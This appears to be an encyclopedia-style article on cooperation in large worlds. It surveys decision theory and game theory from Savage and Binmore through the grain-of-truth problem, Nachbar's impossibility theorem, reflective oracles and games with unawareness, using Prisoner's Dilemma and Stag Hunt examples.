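# Cooperation in Large Worlds

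## What is a large world, and why does it make cooperation harder?

In decision theory, a large world is a decision problem in which the agent cannot list and weigh every relevant situation before acting, as it could in a small world. The statistician L. J. Savage wrote about small worlds in 1954 to mark the limits of his theory of rational choice, and economists and game theorists have since asked how anyone chooses sensibly in large worlds.

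People, firms and states that want to work together usually agree beforehand on who will do what in each case. They may do this through a contract, a treaty, or an understanding that each side will answer a broken promise in kind. This is harder in a large world because partners cannot consider every case. They will never get round to some cases, nobody has thought of others, and in still others the outcome depends on how the partner thinks.

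### Two proverbs

Savage (1972), in *Foundations of Statistics*, the revised edition of the 1954 book, begins with the example of a cook making an omelet. Five good eggs are in a bowl, and a sixth, which may be rotten, lies beside it. The cook can break the sixth egg into the bowl, break it into a saucer to inspect it, or throw it away. Three acts and two states of the egg give six consequences, and the cook can consider all six before acting. The method can also handle more complicated cases. If the cook does not know whether one bad egg spoils a whole omelet, Savage doubles the number of states to cover both possibilities. If a spoiled omelet would require a second decision about breakfast, Savage includes that decision in the act, "break into bowl, and in case of disaster have toast," so that the cook makes a single choice of plan instead of a series of decisions.

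Savage's proverb for this is "Look before you leap." Anyone who followed it to the extreme would have to consider every policy for the rest of their life, in every state the world might be in, and choose one today. Savage calls this "utterly ridiculous" because no human being could come close to doing it, and adds that we cannot even plan a picnic or play a game of chess that way. He also kept the rival proverb, "You can cross that bridge when you come to it." In his view, people do this by isolating a problem small enough that they can look before they leap within it. He had no rule for choosing these small problems and doubted that anyone could write a complete one.

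A small world can never be fully separated from the larger one, because its consequences are themselves gambles in what Savage called the "grand world". In his example, a car buyer named Jones treats "owning the convertible" as a sure outcome when comparing it with a sedan. But the convertible's value to Jones depends on whether a long holiday somewhere warm works out, whether someone in the family falls ill, and how inflation affects savings.

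In *Rational Decisions in Large Worlds*, the economist Ken Binmore (2007) used two proverbs to distinguish small worlds from large ones. A world is small if you can always look before you leap, and large if there are some bridges you can't cross until you come to them. *Are rational actor models rational outside small worlds* gives two examples. A manufacturer who wants to pack 12 ounces of soup in as little tin as possible can use solid geometry to find the best can, and can safely claim that no other design uses less. An aircraft maker designing a flight control system can't safely claim that its design is the best, because the operating conditions are too complex and uncertain.

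Chess has features of both small and large worlds. The rules fix every legal position, so a player with unlimited time could list them all, and Binmore (2017), in *On the Foundations of Decision Theory*, counts any game as a small world "almost by definition". Yet Savage used chess as an example of something nobody can do by considering every possibility before acting. There are too many positions to examine in the time a player has, so in practice chess is a large world.

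### Three obstacles

Chess is hard because there is too much to compute. The player knows what could happen but lacks only the time to work through it all, so a faster computer helps.

A computer cannot help with a situation that nobody has conceived. Standard decision theory begins with a list of labelled states, the "known unknowns", and treats everything off the list as impossible. Dominitz and Manski (2026), in *Decision Theory with Degree of Membership in the State Space*, add one unlabelled residual state for whatever the list leaves out, and let the decision maker assign it a degree of possibility between 0 and 1. Because the decision maker has no idea what any act would lead to in that state, Dominitz and Manski suggest at least bounding how good or bad the outcome could be. This is sensible for one person choosing alone, but two partners who each add a residual state have not thereby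 agreed on anything. People are also not always to blame for missing a possibility. Binmore points out that nobody thinks Isaac Newton should have considered whether velocities near the speed of light add up in the ordinary way.

Not knowing the odds is a milder trouble. *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (2026) reserves "ambiguity" for cases where the probabilities are unknown but knowable, and places these in small worlds alongside ordinary risk. The large world starts where the states themselves are missing. (On that usage chess would not be large at all, which is one reason to keep the computing problem separate.)

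A partner makes it harder to list every possible situation because the partner is also reasoning about the person making the list. What the partner will do depends partly on what they expect in return, so a full list would have to include the partner's reasoning, including their model of the list-maker. If the two are about equally complex, neither can hold a complete copy of the other. Binmore notes that game theorists cannot avoid this problem by assuming that players compute everything instantly and effortlessly, since it sometimes matters that certain propositions are mathematically undecidable.

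"Large" has two other meanings that are easy to confuse with the one used here. It can mean that a game has many players, but such a game may still have few enough situations to list on a page. It can also mean that the physical universe is vast, which may be true and matters for a separate idea called evidential cooperation in large worlds.

### Two games

Game theorists usually study cooperation through a few very small games. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a prosecutor offers two prisoners in separate cells the same deal, and each must either stay silent (cooperate with the other prisoner) or confess (defect). The payoffs below are illustrative. Higher numbers are better, and Row's payoff is listed first.

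| Prisoner's Dilemma | Column cooperates | Column defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Row cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Row defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Row gets more by defecting whatever Column does. Defecting gets Row 5 instead of 3 if Column cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 if Column defects. The same is true for Column, so both defect and get 1 each, when they could have had 3 each by cooperating. Mutual defection is the game's only Nash equilibrium, meaning a set of strategies, one per player, in which no player gains by changing only their own strategy.

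The Stag Hunt goes back to a passage in Rousseau. Two hunters can catch a stag together, or either can catch a hare alone. The payoffs here come from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997, substantially revised in 2025).

| Stag Hunt | Column hunts stag | Column hunts hare |
|---|---|---|
| **Row hunts stag** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **Row hunts hare** | 3, 0 | 3, 3 |

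This game has two Nash equilibria, one where both hunt stag and one where both hunt hare. Both hunters prefer the stag equilibrium, and neither is tempted to betray the other. But a hunter who goes for the stag alone gets nothing, so with these payoffs the stag is worth the risk only if the hunter thinks the chance of the partner joining is above three in four. Some critics of the Prisoner's Dilemma, including Binmore, think something like the Stag Hunt is a better model of cooperation, because a problem has no solution if its good outcome is not an equilibrium.

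In a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, the game played in each period is called the stage game. If both players know that they will play it exactly ten times, they have no reason to cooperate in the tenth round, hence none in the ninth, and so on back to the first. This reasoning, called backward induction, requires each player to be certain that the other is rational, and certain that the other is certain too. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, David Kreps and colleagues showed in 1982 that a small doubt about the other player's rationality can sustain cooperation until close to the end, so uncertainty about how a partner thinks can sometimes help.

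If the players never know which round is the last, backward induction has no starting point. Game theorists describe such games with a discount factor δ, a number between 0 and 1 that measures how much a payoff next round is worth relative to the same payoff now. It can also stand for the probability that there is a next round. Suppose both players follow a plan called Grim, which is to cooperate until the other player defects and then defect forever. A player who always cooperates gets 3 + 3δ + 3δ² + …, or 3/(1 − δ). A player who defects now gets 5 once and 1 in every later round, which is worth 5 + δ/(1 − δ). Cooperating is at least as good as defecting whenever δ is at least one half.

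Grim is one of many equilibria. According to the folk theorem, if the players care enough about the future, almost any pattern of play that leaves each of them better off than the punishment would can be an equilibrium. The repeated Prisoner's Dilemma has equilibria with cooperation in every round, in half of the rounds, and in none. Repetition therefore makes cooperation possible, but the players still have to arrive at the same equilibrium.

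### How many plans there are

A strategy in the folk theorem specifies what the player does in every situation the game can reach. Specifying all of this is demanding even for the Prisoner's Dilemma.

Each round can end in four ways, since each of the two players either cooperates or defects. There is one possible history before the first round (the empty one), 4 after one round, 16 after two, and 4^t after t rounds. In a game of T rounds, a plan that conditions on all past moves therefore has 1 + 4 + 16 + … + 4^(T − 1) = (4^T − 1)/3 decision points. The plan specifies one of two moves at each point, so there are 2^((4^T − 1)/3) possible plans.

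| Rounds | Decision points | Plans |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 5 | 32 |
| 3 | 21 | 2,097,152 |
| 5 | 341 | about 4.5 × 10^102 |
| 10 | 349,525 | a number with over 105,000 digits |

Even with only two players, two moves and payoffs that never change, a five-round game has more possible plans than the observable universe has atoms. That count is somewhat inflated, because a player who follows a plan knows their own moves and will never reach many of the decision points. *The world of strategies with memory* (2019) counts plans that react only to the opponent's moves. This gives 128 plans for three rounds, but about two billion for five and roughly 9 × 10^307 for ten.

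Artificial intelligence researchers ran into the same problem in the 1980s. Some of them proposed giving a robot a "universal plan", a table that pairs every possible situation with an action. The robot would read its sensors and look up what to do. In *Universal Planning* (1989), Ginsberg argued that the table must in general grow exponentially with the complexity of the domain. A robot with n independent yes-or-no sensors faces 2^n situations, so thirty sensors produce about a billion. Compressing the table into a circuit does not usually avoid this growth. Ginsberg found that there are far fewer small circuits than tables, so a typical table needs on the order of 2^n logic gates. A circuit that decides only whether to act still needs about that many.

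In Ginsberg's best illustration, a person is trying to stack two blocks while a second agent, a baby, keeps moving the first one. After a couple of rounds, the person will try something new, such as carrying both blocks at once or shutting the baby in the bathroom. Which of these is sensible depends on many things, including whose baby it is. Ginsberg concluded that an agent in such a domain has to observe and think before it acts.

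Chapman (1989), in *Penguins Can Make Cake*, replied that the count applies to arbitrary tables, and real tasks are not arbitrary. The same argument would make vision impossible, since an image has far too many pixels. Ginsberg had given stacking nine blocks to spell "fruitcake" as an example of a hard task, so Chapman wrote Blockhead, a program that copies stacks from a set of 45 blocks. The blocks have about 10^56 arrangements, and Blockhead acts correctly in all of them using a visual system and a circuit of 152 gates. It tracks a few marked blocks and ignores the rest, because it can clear a block without identifying the blocks on top of it.

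Chapman is right about the mathematics, and the reply seriously weakens any claim that large tables are always necessary. But Chapman knew the task before writing Blockhead, and so knew what could be safely ignored. Chapman grants that Pengi, the more ambitious system behind the same approach, cannot detect certain kinds of novelty. Ginsberg never denied that one can plan for all the reasonably likely contingencies. Neither has a compact table for situations that the designer did not foresee.

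### Ways out

An agent that cannot fill in the whole table can base its choices on less information. In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, this usually means remembering only the last few rounds. A player has 16 deterministic plans to choose from when looking back one round, 65,536 when looking back two, and about 1.8 × 10^19 when looking back three. *Simple evolution drives direct reciprocity to maximum payoff in social dilemmas* (2026) calls a systematic search of the three-round plans infeasible.

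Fortunately, cooperation does not need most of them. Glynatsi, Nowak and Hilbe (2024), in *Conditional cooperation with longer memory*, studied players who only count how often the other cooperated in the last n rounds, in a game where cooperating costs c and gives the other player b. Such a player can sustain full cooperation in equilibrium by always cooperating after no defections, and cooperating with probability at most 1 − (k/n)(c/b) after k defections. If b is three times c and the player remembers three rounds, it can cooperate with probability up to 8/9 after one defection and up to 2/3 after three. An opponent gains nothing by deviating, even with a longer memory or a more complex strategy. This assumes that every round is the same game and that both players can tell what counts as a defection.

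An agent can also leave some decisions for later. *In Defense of Reaction Plans as Caches* (Schoppers, 1989) defends storing ready responses for classes of situations. An agent can use such a store for routine cases and think afresh about the others. To do this, a single agent mostly needs time to think. When two partners leave a case open, neither can foresee what the other will choose, so each also has to trust the other's choice.

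Or it can condition on a shared principle, an option that everyone finds prominent, or the kind of agent the partner is, rather than on the situation. The philosopher David Gauthier proposed a player who cooperates exactly when the other would cooperate in return, whatever the history of the game. Peter Danielson later wrote a program that comes close to this. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it cooperates with copies of itself and defects against programs that always defect, but it cannot be coherently paired with some other programs.

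## Can players form sound beliefs about each other in a large world?

The Bayesian answer is yes. A player lists every possibility, gives each one a probability, and revises the probabilities by Bayes' rule as evidence comes in. Savage proved that anyone whose choices satisfy certain consistency axioms behaves as though doing this, starting from some set of probabilities called a prior. Two people may have different priors, but if the list of possibilities is finite and a person's prior gives each of them some probability, enough evidence will bring that person's beliefs to the truth. Players can treat a partner the same way. They start with a prior over the strategies the partner might be using, choose the best reply to that prior, and learn about the partner as the game goes on.

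### Where priors come from

Binmore objects that Savage's axioms require only that a person's choices be consistent with one another, so they do not make beliefs accurate. *Rationality of Belief* gives the example of a graduate student who is certain of being among the best economists in the world, yet can satisfy every axiom. Physicists, on the other hand, still use quantum theory and relativity, although the two are inconsistent where they overlap, because each predicts well in its own domain.

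On Binmore's reading, Savage valued consistency as a way of testing gut feelings. Before acting, a person asks what they would believe after every possible course of events. The answers will probably conflict, so the person adjusts them until they are consistent, relying most on the judgments they are most confident in. Savage revised his own answers this way after learning that they were inconsistent on a problem posed by the economist Maurice Allais. The person arrives at a single prior only at the end of this process. All the adjusted beliefs follow from it, so Bayes' rule just saves the person from having to remember them. In a large world, nobody can finish this process. When something happens that a person never considered, their old probabilities don't reflect its implications, and they may have good reason to rethink their beliefs instead of updating.

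Binmore (2015), in *A minimal extension of Bayesian decision theory*, proposed a rule for assigning probabilities after such a surprise. The person keeps the old probabilities for the old events. Each new event gets a lower probability, equal to that of the largest old event inside it, and an upper probability, equal to that of the smallest old event containing it. Binmore argues for valuing a bet on the new event at the midpoint of these two probabilities.

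In the example, a blind anthropologist from Mars is at a roulette table where people bet only on low numbers (1 to 18) or high ones (19 to 36), and comes to assign each a probability of 1/2. Then a new player starts betting on odd and even. The only old event contained in "odd and low" is the impossible one, and the smallest old event that contains it is "low", so its lower probability is 0, its upper probability is 1/2, and its value is 1/4. That looks like ordinary probability, but the values need not add up. If the newcomer's bets had split the low numbers into three groups, each group would get 1/4, for a total of 3/4, while "low" itself stayed at 1/2. Binmore accepts this and replaces expected utility with a more complicated formula. The proposal covers only how one person should value bets just after a surprise, and offers little help in guessing how an equally surprised partner will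 act.

Bayesians have two good replies. They can use priors that have worked well on similar problems, which Binmore does not object to. Or they can include every hypothesis that a computer program can generate, as the Solomonoff prior does. It gives each hypothesis a weight of about 2^(−K), where K is the length of the shortest program that generates it. With this prior, Newton's hypotheses would have included relativity. This answers much of the objection for a person facing nature, if we set aside the fact that nobody could do the calculation.

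Weighing every computable hypothesis is a weaker answer when the player has a partner. No computer can do this, so a player who does is not among the hypotheses they weigh. If two such players meet, each has left the other out. Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein (2016) note in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* that a Bayesian agent usually has to be more powerful than its environment. This cannot hold for both players when each is part of the other's environment.

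### A grain of truth

In 1993 the game theorists Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer gave a sufficient condition for players to learn to predict each other in a game repeated forever. Each player has a prior over the other's strategies and plays a best reply to it. The condition is that each prior contains a "grain of truth", which means it gives some probability, however small, to the strategy the other player actually uses. The players then learn to predict each other's next moves as well as if they knew each other's strategies, and play comes to resemble a Nash equilibrium of the repeated game. They need not start in equilibrium or have the same prior.

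The encyclopedia article *Belief Learning* describes limits to the result. Players learn to predict only what actually happens, so they may be wrong forever about how a partner would react to a move that nobody makes. And because of the folk theorem, they may approach an equilibrium with permanent cooperation or one with permanent defection.

The grain of truth condition is easy to meet in some cases. One example is the set of all strategies of the form "cooperate until round t or until the other defects, then defect forever", including the one that never defects first. A patient player who expects a partner to defect in round 20 does best to defect in round 19, and that strategy is also in the set. Best replies are always in the set, so both players have a grain of truth whatever their priors. They end up either cooperating forever or defecting forever.

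Leike and colleagues point out that this no longer holds once Tit for Tat is added to the list of strategies. Tit for Tat cooperates first and then copies the partner's last move. Suppose Row has defected and both players are now defecting. Row cannot tell whether Column is punishing forever or playing Tit for Tat. With the payoffs used earlier, cooperating once lowers Row's payoff by 1 in that round. If Column is playing Tit for Tat, it also restores cooperation and gives Row 3 instead of 1 in every later round, a gain worth 18 at a discount factor of 0.9. The attempt is therefore worthwhile if Row thinks the chance of Tit for Tat is above 1 in 18. But the strategy of cooperating once and going back to defecting if that fails is not on the list, so a partner who considers only the list gives it zero probability.

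*Prediction, Optimization, and Learning in Repeated Games* (Nachbar, 1996) gives an even smaller example. Two players each choose heads or tails every round, and both win if they match. Each thinks the other is playing always heads, always tails, or a fair coin. The best reply is to guess once and then match what the other did, which is none of those three strategies. Suppose Row's first guess is heads and Column's is tails. In the second round Row switches to tails and Column to heads. Each has now seen the other play both sides, so each concludes that the other is flipping a coin. Against a coin every move is equally good, so neither has a reason to change, and they can go on mismatching forever. However many heads Column plays in a row, Row will still believe Column is flipping a coin, because Row's prior gives no probability to "tails once, then heads". Nachbar grants that real people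 would probably just talk to each other, but the example is about whether learning from play is enough.

### Two impossibility results

Nachbar's 1997 theorem shows that a longer list does not generally help. It concerns two players who know the game, repeat it forever and discount future payoffs. Each has a set of "conventional" strategies and uses one of them whenever it is a best reply. The sets must be neutral, which means, among other things, that they treat both players alike and do not depend on payoffs. If they contain a strategy, they also contain trivial variants of it, such as the one that swaps heads and tails. If they contain a strategy that randomizes, they also contain a deterministic version of it. Examples of neutral sets are all strategies that depend only on the last k rounds and all strategies that a finite program can carry out.

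Ideally, the players' beliefs would let them learn to predict each other whenever both use conventional strategies, and would give each player a conventional best reply. Nachbar proved that no beliefs do both if neither player has a weakly dominant strategy (one that is never worse than any other) and both are sufficiently impatient. In some games, including Matching Pennies and Battle of the Sexes, this holds however patient the players are. The Stag Hunt has no weakly dominant strategy, so the theorem applies to it when the players are sufficiently impatient. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, very impatient players defect.

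The proof idea is easiest to see in Matching Pennies, where Row wins if the coins match and Column wins if they differ. Column can beat any deterministic strategy of Row's in every round by running the same program and playing the opposite side. Row's strategy can be a best reply only if Row is sure that Column won't do this. But Column's program is a trivial variant of Row's, so a neutral set includes it. In Nachbar's summary, each player chooses a strategy that the opponent was certain would not occur. Randomizing doesn't help, because if a random strategy is a best reply, so is every deterministic strategy it mixes. Allowing every possible strategy doesn't help either, because for any way of predicting a player, there is a strategy that does the opposite.

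Nachbar (2005), in *Beliefs in Repeated Games*, extended the result to a more general definition of a diverse set of strategies. According to *Belief Learning*, it also holds if players only come very close to a best reply. The article adds that these results do not prove that players will fail to reach equilibrium. In many games, some simple ways of learning reach it even though the players' best replies lie outside the strategies they consider. The theorem is about which beliefs are possible. If players can learn to predict every strategy in their sets, and each set contains a best reply, then the sets must leave out some variants that diversity would require, so the players are partly coordinated before the game begins.

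Foster and Young (2001), in *On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents*, made no assumptions about priors. In their example, two people play Matching Pennies every day for an ice cream cone, a milk shake, a coke or a bag of chips, depending on which sides they play. Neither knows how much the other likes each prize. If Row is confident that Column will play tails, Row plays tails for certain. A Column who predicts well foresees this and plays heads, which makes Row's prediction wrong. For both to predict well, at least one must randomize. A perfectly rational player randomizes only when indifferent between heads and tails, which requires their tastes to satisfy an exact equation set by their current prediction. If tastes are drawn from a continuous range, the probability of this is zero.

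The theorem applies to two-player zero-sum games in which both players mix over all their actions in every equilibrium. Each payoff changes once by a small random amount before play begins, and each player sees only their own payoffs. The players optimize exactly, may be patient or impatient, and learn only from observed actions. If the random amounts are small enough, for almost all payoffs it is certain that at least one player never learns to predict the other and that play does not come close to a Nash equilibrium.

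This result is less bad for cooperation than it sounds, because players in Matching Pennies gain by being unpredictable, while a stag hunter wants the partner to predict their move. Foster and Young extend the result to any finite game with normally distributed payoff errors, but there they show only that failure has a positive probability, because the errors might produce a game like Matching Pennies. The argument also assumes that players will abandon a 50:50 mix for even the tiniest gain.

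### A list that contains its own best replies

A player could predict a partner by simulating them. But if the partner does the same, each simulation has to contain the other, and neither finishes. *Reflective Oracles* (2015) introduced a mathematical device that avoids this. In computer science, an oracle is an imaginary black box that a program can query. A reflective oracle takes a program and a number p, and returns 1 if the program outputs 1 with probability above p, and 0 if the probability is below p. The program can itself query the oracle. If the probability is exactly p, or the program might never halt, the oracle may return a random answer.

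The oracle's randomness prevents a paradox. A program could query the oracle about whether its own output is more likely to be 1 or 0, and then output whichever is less likely. Any definite answer would be wrong. If the oracle instead returns 1 half the time, the program also outputs 1 half the time, which is consistent with the oracle's answers.

Leike and colleagues used this to build a very large class of strategies, containing every strategy that a program with access to the oracle can carry out, including all computable ones. Such a program can also calculate a Bayesian prior over the whole class and a best reply to that prior. To choose between two actions, the player builds a program that outputs 1 with probability above one half exactly when the first action has the higher expected value, and queries the oracle about it. If the actions are equally good, the oracle may choose at random.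 Because the best reply is in the class, Bayesian players who use the class have a grain of truth about each other.

The construction seems to get around Nachbar's theorem by giving up part of neutrality. Leike and colleagues note that deterministic versions of their optimal strategies typically fall outside the class, whereas a neutral set must include some of them. All the players must also share one oracle. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) describes this oracle as selecting a commonly known fixed point for the players' beliefs. That looks a lot like the coordination before the game that Nachbar said was necessary.

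No computer can implement a reflective oracle, but Leike and colleagues proved that one is "limit-computable", meaning that a program can keep revising its answers so that they converge on the right ones. The program tries out rounded answers to the first k queries, checks them for consistency by running the programs they ask about for k steps, and backtracks when it gets stuck, but it never indicates when an answer is close enough to use.

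If the players don't know the game either, a grain of truth is not enough to guarantee that play approaches equilibrium. A Bayesian player may start out nearly certain that departing from some routine leads to zero reward forever, so it never departs and never learns otherwise. Leike and colleagues show that two such players of Matching Pennies can get stuck, with one repeating heads, heads, tails and the other always playing heads. They propose Thompson sampling, in which the player picks a hypothesis at random according to its current probability, acts on it for a while, and then picks again. This produces enough exploration for play to approach equilibrium in any computable game. Wyeth and colleagues found that Leike and colleagues' 2016 paper had not fully solved Kalai and Lehrer's original problem, about ordinary Bayesians in a known repeated game, and supplied the missing proof.

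### Agents that predict themselves

All these players treat their own choice as separate from the world they are predicting. Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, 2025) instead study "embedded" agents, which have beliefs about whole universes that include themselves. Such an agent predicts its own actions as well as its observations. If it and another agent are copies of the same AI model, for instance, its own actions can be evidence about what the other will do, even if neither can read the other's code.

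Suppose Row in the Prisoner's Dilemma thinks that Column will make the same choice as Row with probability r. Cooperating is worth 3r to Row and defecting is worth r + 5(1 − r), so cooperating is better when r is above 5/7. A player who treats the choices as independent gives Column the same chance of cooperating either way, and so always expects to do better by defecting. With an exact copy, r is 1 and the embedded agent cooperates. The embedded agent's reasoning follows evidential decision theory, which recommends the act that would be the best news about the world. Causal decision theory evaluates an act only by what it causes, and recommends defecting even against a copy.

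Meulemans and colleagues prove that embedded agents with a grain of truth come close to a "subjective embedded equilibrium", in which each agent's policy is the best reply to its own beliefs, including its beliefs about how similar the others are. They obtain the grain of truth from reflective oracles, so the same limits on computability apply. They also prove that a Solomonoff prior always makes an agent's own policy informative about its environment, because a universe containing similar agents takes fewer bits to describe. But "informative" may mean an r barely above one half, and cooperation under these payoffs requires 5/7. The beliefs that support the equilibrium may also be false. An agent that always cooperates never sees what its partners would have done had it defected, so it could remain wrong about the similarity indefinitely.

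### Doing without the true hypothesis

Players can sometimes reach equilibrium even when their beliefs about each other are false. In fictitious play, a model from 1951, each player assumes that the other chooses at random with fixed odds, and estimates those odds from past moves. Neither player behaves that way, but *Belief Learning* reports that in a version where players optimize slightly imperfectly, play approaches equilibrium in all zero-sum games and all games where the players' interests coincide.

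That need not be the equilibrium the players prefer. In the Stag Hunt above, stag is worth hunting only if the partner's chance of joining is over 75 percent. Two players who start by putting that chance at 80 percent both hunt stag, see their optimism confirmed, and continue. Two who start at 50 percent both hunt hare, become more pessimistic, and never try for the stag, even though they too learn to predict each other very well.

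Foster and Young later studied players who usually act on predictions from one fixed method but occasionally replace that method with another. This is closer to Binmore's picture of someone rethinking after a surprise. But Sergiu Hart and Andreu Mas-Colell showed that if players have limited memory and don't respond directly to each other's payoffs, every learning rule fails to reach equilibrium in some games.

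In infra-Bayesianism, a theory from AI alignment research, an agent's hypotheses describe only part of the world, and the agent assumes the worst about the rest. *Fixed points in mortal population games* calls infra-Bayesianism a possible solution to the grain of truth problem, since an agent can have a partial model of a partner too complex to model fully.

A simple case shows how this could support cooperation. Suppose Row's only hypothesis about Column is "Column cooperates as long as I always have". It leaves open what happens after Row defects, so Row assumes that Column would then defect forever. Row then faces the same choice as against Grim, and cooperates if δ is at least one half, without knowing how Column would actually respond to a defection. The hypothesis can cover much less than a full strategy, but it still has to be true. A pessimist with no hypothesis about Column would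 expect defection whatever they did, and so would defect.

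## What happens when players have not thought of every move?

So far, both players have known every move in the game, even when they mispredicted their partner's choice. In a large world, a partner may have a move that the player has never thought of. Schipper (2014) defines this unawareness as a lack of conception rather than a lack of information. An admiral who doesn't know whether the enemy will send its submarines lacks information, but one who has never imagined a submarine is unaware.

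### Unawareness and low probability

It is tempting to treat unawareness as a very low probability, or a probability of zero, but the two lead to different choices. Someone who gives an event zero probability is certain that it won't happen, and so would pay almost $10 for a ticket worth $10 if it doesn't. Schipper, in *Awareness-Dependent Subjective Expected Utility*, finds that a person is unaware of an event exactly when their choices treat both the event and its negation as "null", meaning that what they would get in either case has no effect on what they choose. No probability can produce this, because the probabilities of an event and its negation add up to 1. (The test is hard to carry out, since offering someone the ticket tells them about the event.)

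A player who thinks betrayal unlikely can still watch for it or insure against it, and can become more worried as evidence comes in. A player who has never thought of betrayal can do none of this. Bayes' rule cannot add the missing possibility, because it only moves probability between possibilities the player has already considered.

A standard state space also cannot describe a player who has not thought of every move. In the standard model, each state specifies the answer to every question, and a person knows whatever is true in all the states they consider possible. Eddie Dekel, Barton Lipman and Aldo Rustichini proved in 1998 that a person in this model who is unaware of even one thing is unaware of everything, as *Interactive Unawareness* (Heifetz, Meier and Schipper, 2005) recounts.

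The proof needs three conditions. First, if you are unaware of something, you don't know it, and you don't know that you don't know it. Second, you are also unaware that you are unaware of it. Third, you can never know that you are unaware of a particular thing. Now suppose Column is unaware of a move X. By the second condition, Column is unaware of the fact "Column is unaware of X". By the first, Column does not know that they don't know this fact. But by the third, it is true in every state that Column doesn't know it. So Column fails to know something that is true in every state. In the standard model, anyone who knows one thing also knows everything that follows from it, including whatever is true in every state, so Column must know nothing.

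Heifetz, Meier and Schipper avoid this by using several state spaces, some with a richer vocabulary than others. A person who has never thought of X reasons in a space whose vocabulary cannot express X. Someone who knows about X can reason about that person from a richer space.

### One game for each point of view

Feinberg (2021), in *Games with Unawareness*, does something similar with moves. A game with unawareness is a collection of ordinary games. It includes the game as Row sees it, the game as Row thinks Column sees it, the game as Row thinks Column thinks Row sees it, and so on. Players choose a best reply in the game they see, given what they expect their partner to do in the game they think the partner sees. Players who haven't thought of a move cannot believe that their partner knows about it.

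Suppose two partners can each work on a joint project (J) or work separately (S). Only one of them, Row, has also thought of X, a way of taking over the joint project.

| | Column plays J | Column plays S |
|---|---|---|
| **Row plays J** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **Row plays S** | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |
| **Row plays X (only Row knows of it)** | 5, −1 | 1, 2 |

Column sees only the first two rows and assumes that Row does too. Those rows make a game much like the Stag Hunt, in which Column does better with J if the chance of Row playing J is more than two in three. If the two have worked together well for years, Column will expect Row to play J and will play J too. This reasoning is correct for the game Column sees, but Row foresees it and plays X, a move Column has not thought of. Row then gets 5 instead of 4, and Column gets −1.

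After that, both see the whole table. X is better for Row than J whatever Column does (5 instead of 4, or 1 instead of 0), so Column can rule out J for Row. Against either of Row's other moves, Column gets 2 from S but only 0 or −1 from J. If Column plays S, Row gets 2 from S but only 1 from X. Removing bad moves step by step, which is called iterated dominance, leaves only (S, S). The partners now get 2 each. They got 4 each before only because neither had thought of X.

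In a single round, Row could not have saved the partnership by telling Column about X beforehand, because Column would have gone through the same steps and played S. Telling Column would only have spared Column the loss.

Even when both players know every move, the outcome can depend on what each thinks the other knows. In one of Feinberg's examples, the full game's only Nash equilibrium gives Alice and Bob 2 each, but Alice wrongly thinks Bob doesn't know about one of her moves. She expects him to play the equilibrium of the game without that move, where each would get 3, and plans to use the move to get 4. Bob knows she believes this, so he protects himself. Alice ends up with 0 and Bob with 1.

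Halpern and Rêgo (2007), in *Extensive Games with Possibly Unaware Players*, study games in which players move in turn and may discover new moves as they play. They point out that a player can't have a complete strategy for such a game, because no one can plan for discovering something they have never conceived of. So they treat a player who comes to see a different game as a different player. In their "generalized Nash equilibrium", each version of each player makes a best reply in the game that version believes is real. To prove that such an equilibrium always exists, they join all the games into one large ordinary game, in which chance first picks one of the games and each version counts as a separate player.

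Unawareness can also prevent cooperation from starting. In Halpern and Rêgo's main example, player A can stop at once, which gives both players 1, or pass the move to B. B can then choose an outcome worth 2 to A and 3 to B, or one worth 0 to A and 2 to B. If A is sure that B knows both options, A can safely pass. But if A thinks there is a probability p that B has never thought of the better option, passing is worth 2(1 − p) to A, so A passes only if p is below one half. If p is higher, A stops and both get 1, even if B did know about the better option.

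Heifetz, Meier and Schipper describe such games with a "forest" of game trees, some of which leave out moves that others contain. They repeatedly remove strategies that no sensible player would use, instead of looking for an equilibrium. When it is a player's turn, the player may have in mind a tree with fewer moves than the actual one. A player who is aware of more moves can work out what a less aware partner would consider foolish, and rule that out too.

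### Games that destroy themselves

Game theorists often think of an equilibrium as a steady state, which players reach once they have learned what to expect from each other. Schipper (2021), in *Discovery and Equilibrium in Games with Unawareness*, argues that the equilibria proposed for games with unawareness can't generally be understood this way. When Row plays X and Column plays J, each makes a best reply in the game as they see it. But they can't keep doing so, because Column has now seen X. Schipper calls such games "self-destroying", because rational play changes how a player sees the game.

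In Schipper's simplest example, a principal can delegate a task to an agent or do it alone. The principal knows about only two of the agent's three options and delegates, because that looks better whichever of the two the agent picks. The agent picks the third, which gives the agent 10 and the principal nothing. Next time, the principal does the work alone. Schipper distinguishes this kind of discovery, in which a player adds possibilities they had never conceived, from learning, in which a player discards possibilities.

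Schipper therefore follows the players' views of the game along with their behavior. The players play, add what they discover to their views, and play the resulting game. In each game they use only "rationalizable" strategies, roughly those that are best replies to some reasonable belief about what other rational players will do. A finite game has only so many moves to discover, and the players don't forget any, so the discoveries eventually stop. Schipper calls a game "self-confirming" if rational play in it gives nobody a reason to change their view.

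The theorem is that, for any finite game with unawareness, some discovery process with rationalizable play leads to a self-confirming game that has a self-confirming equilibrium. In such an equilibrium, each player makes a best reply to their own beliefs and sees nothing that contradicts those beliefs.

The players may still be unaware of a lot. Suppose Column had expected S from the start and so played S. Row would have played S too, since X yields only 1 against S. They would have kept playing (S, S), and Column would never have found out about X. They would behave as they do after the betrayal, but Column would have a different view of the game. If neither partner ever thinks of X, joint work, which gives each of them 4, can also continue indefinitely.

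Another of Schipper's examples shows that unawareness can keep players from a better outcome forever. The principal now has a move that would lead to the best outcome for both, but can use it only if the agent first makes a certain choice. The agent has never thought of the principal's move, so that choice looks bad and the agent never makes it. The principal would like to explain, but the game gives them no way to communicate. Schipper thinks people in most real situations probably remain unaware of some moves. Talking won't always help, because some people gain by keeping quiet. In one of Feinberg's examples, a café owner doesn't warn a baker about roadworks because, if warned, the baker could deliver late and still charge full price.

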